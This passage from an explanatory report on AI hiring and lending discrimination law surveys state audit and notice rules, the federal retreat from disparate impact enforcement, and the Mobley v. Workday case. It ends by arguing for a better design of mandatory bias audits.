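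Colorado has moved furthest from auditing. The legislature postponed the 2024 act, which required yearly assessments, and then replaced it before it took effect. Under the new act, people receive notice that a system is in use, an explanation if the decision goes against them, and a chance to have it reviewed. These rights help someone whose file contains a mistake but do little about a disparity, because an applicant can't tell from one explanation whether the system rejects women twice as often as men.

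California's privacy regulator has given businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with its rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by having a person make the decision, provided that person knows how to interpret the output, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This standard is more demanding than New York's, which is based on how much weight the output carries, but it still rests on the assumption that human review works.

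Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer liable for discrimination by its software. Courts can consider whether and how well the employer tested for bias, and how it responded to the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and an auditor or plaintiff could examine them.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Illinois law bans AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions, and bans the use of postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. The state's detailed rules on notices were still on hold in June 2026. Connecticut will require employers to state a tool's name and purpose, the data it analyses and where the data comes from. An employer there can't defend itself by blaming the software, but a court may take the employer's anti-bias testing into account.

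### The federal retreat from disparate impact

An audit of outcomes matters most to an employer or lender if an unjustified disparity is illegal. In April 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules (Executive Order 14281). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The consumer finance regulator removed disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026.

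An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue even if the commission won't help them. Losing that help is still a large practical loss, because the commission can demand an employer's records during an investigation, while an individual can't easily obtain them before suing.

In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The housing department can change its own regulations and priorities, but it can't overturn that ruling. The Act applies to mortgages as well as to sales and rentals, so a mortgage lender still has reason to test its model.

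Borrowers have less protection on other loans. The federal credit discrimination statute doesn't mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute covers it. A court could still disagree with the regulator, but for now a company that arranges personal loans, as Upstart does, faces most of its risk under state law. In July 2025, for example, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts's attorney general, who alleged among other things that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing.

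Disparate treatment remains illegal under federal law throughout. A company that stops looking at outcomes may therefore still need matched-case tests.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the provider's liability

Most discrimination law applies to employers, but one provider's software may screen applicants for thousands of them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none of them. He said one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in a California federal court in 2023.

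Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that Workday could be liable for discrimination if employers had handed its software their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She distinguished this from a spreadsheet, which an employer can use to sort applicants but which takes no part in choosing them. She rejected the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency.

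In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which allows other applicants aged 40 or over to join. Workday told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday acted as an agent. In October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed the case among those testing providers' liability.

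The age claim could fail for reasons unrelated to the software. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants, as opposed to existing employees, sue over disparate impact. Those rulings don't bind courts in California.

If Mobley's theory succeeds, providers will have a strong reason to test their products and give auditors access. That would correct an odd feature of Local Law 144, which places the whole duty on employers even though they often can't inspect the tool. But a New York bias audit would not have helped with Mobley's main claim, because it doesn't test for age bias.

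### Should the law require audits?

The best argument for compulsory audits is that without them, companies have a legal incentive not to look for discrimination. Even New York's weak law produced new evidence. Gerchick and colleagues could analyse 116 audits only because employers had to publish them. The law also created a market for auditors, who may get better with practice.

Opponents can point to the same evidence, because the law imposed costs on employers that complied and almost none on those that ignored it. An honest employer may publish a ratio of 0.70 and be sued, while a competitor with the same tool decides the law doesn't apply and publishes nothing. Audits based on random numbers or missing data can also amount to audit-washing.

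Audits and liability work better together than either does alone. Some say governments should punish discriminatory results and let companies decide how to avoid them, as Illinois does. A small firm can then spend its money on fixing a problem instead of buying a report, and the law applies no matter how little the firm says it relies on the software. But liability works only if someone can detect the discrimination, which takes records from many applicants. Mobley needed years of litigation to get as far as he has, and federal agencies have largely stopped looking for disparate impact.

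New York's experience is fair evidence against the design of its law, but only weak evidence against compulsory audits in general. The city let employers decide for themselves whether the law applied to them, set no consequences for a bad audit result, kept no central register and gave enforcement to a department that lacked both the expertise and the money for it. No study has measured whether discrimination in hiring fell, and none could do so reliably while nobody knows which employers use these tools.

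A better law would cover any software that scores, ranks or filters applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. This would remove most of the employer's discretion over whether the law applies. Providers would have to supply the data an auditor needs, and employers would have to file each audit with the regulator, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, including the share of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. An impact ratio below a set level should trigger a duty to investigate and respond, not an automatic finding of discrimination.

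The law also has to address employers' fear of publishing a bad result. Complete immunity for any employer that commissions an audit would be too generous, because a lenient auditor could then sell protection from lawsuits. In Connecticut and California, a court may give an employer credit for its testing but can still find that it discriminated, which is a more sensible compromise. An employer that tested its tool carefully and fixed the problems it found would be better off than one that did no testing.
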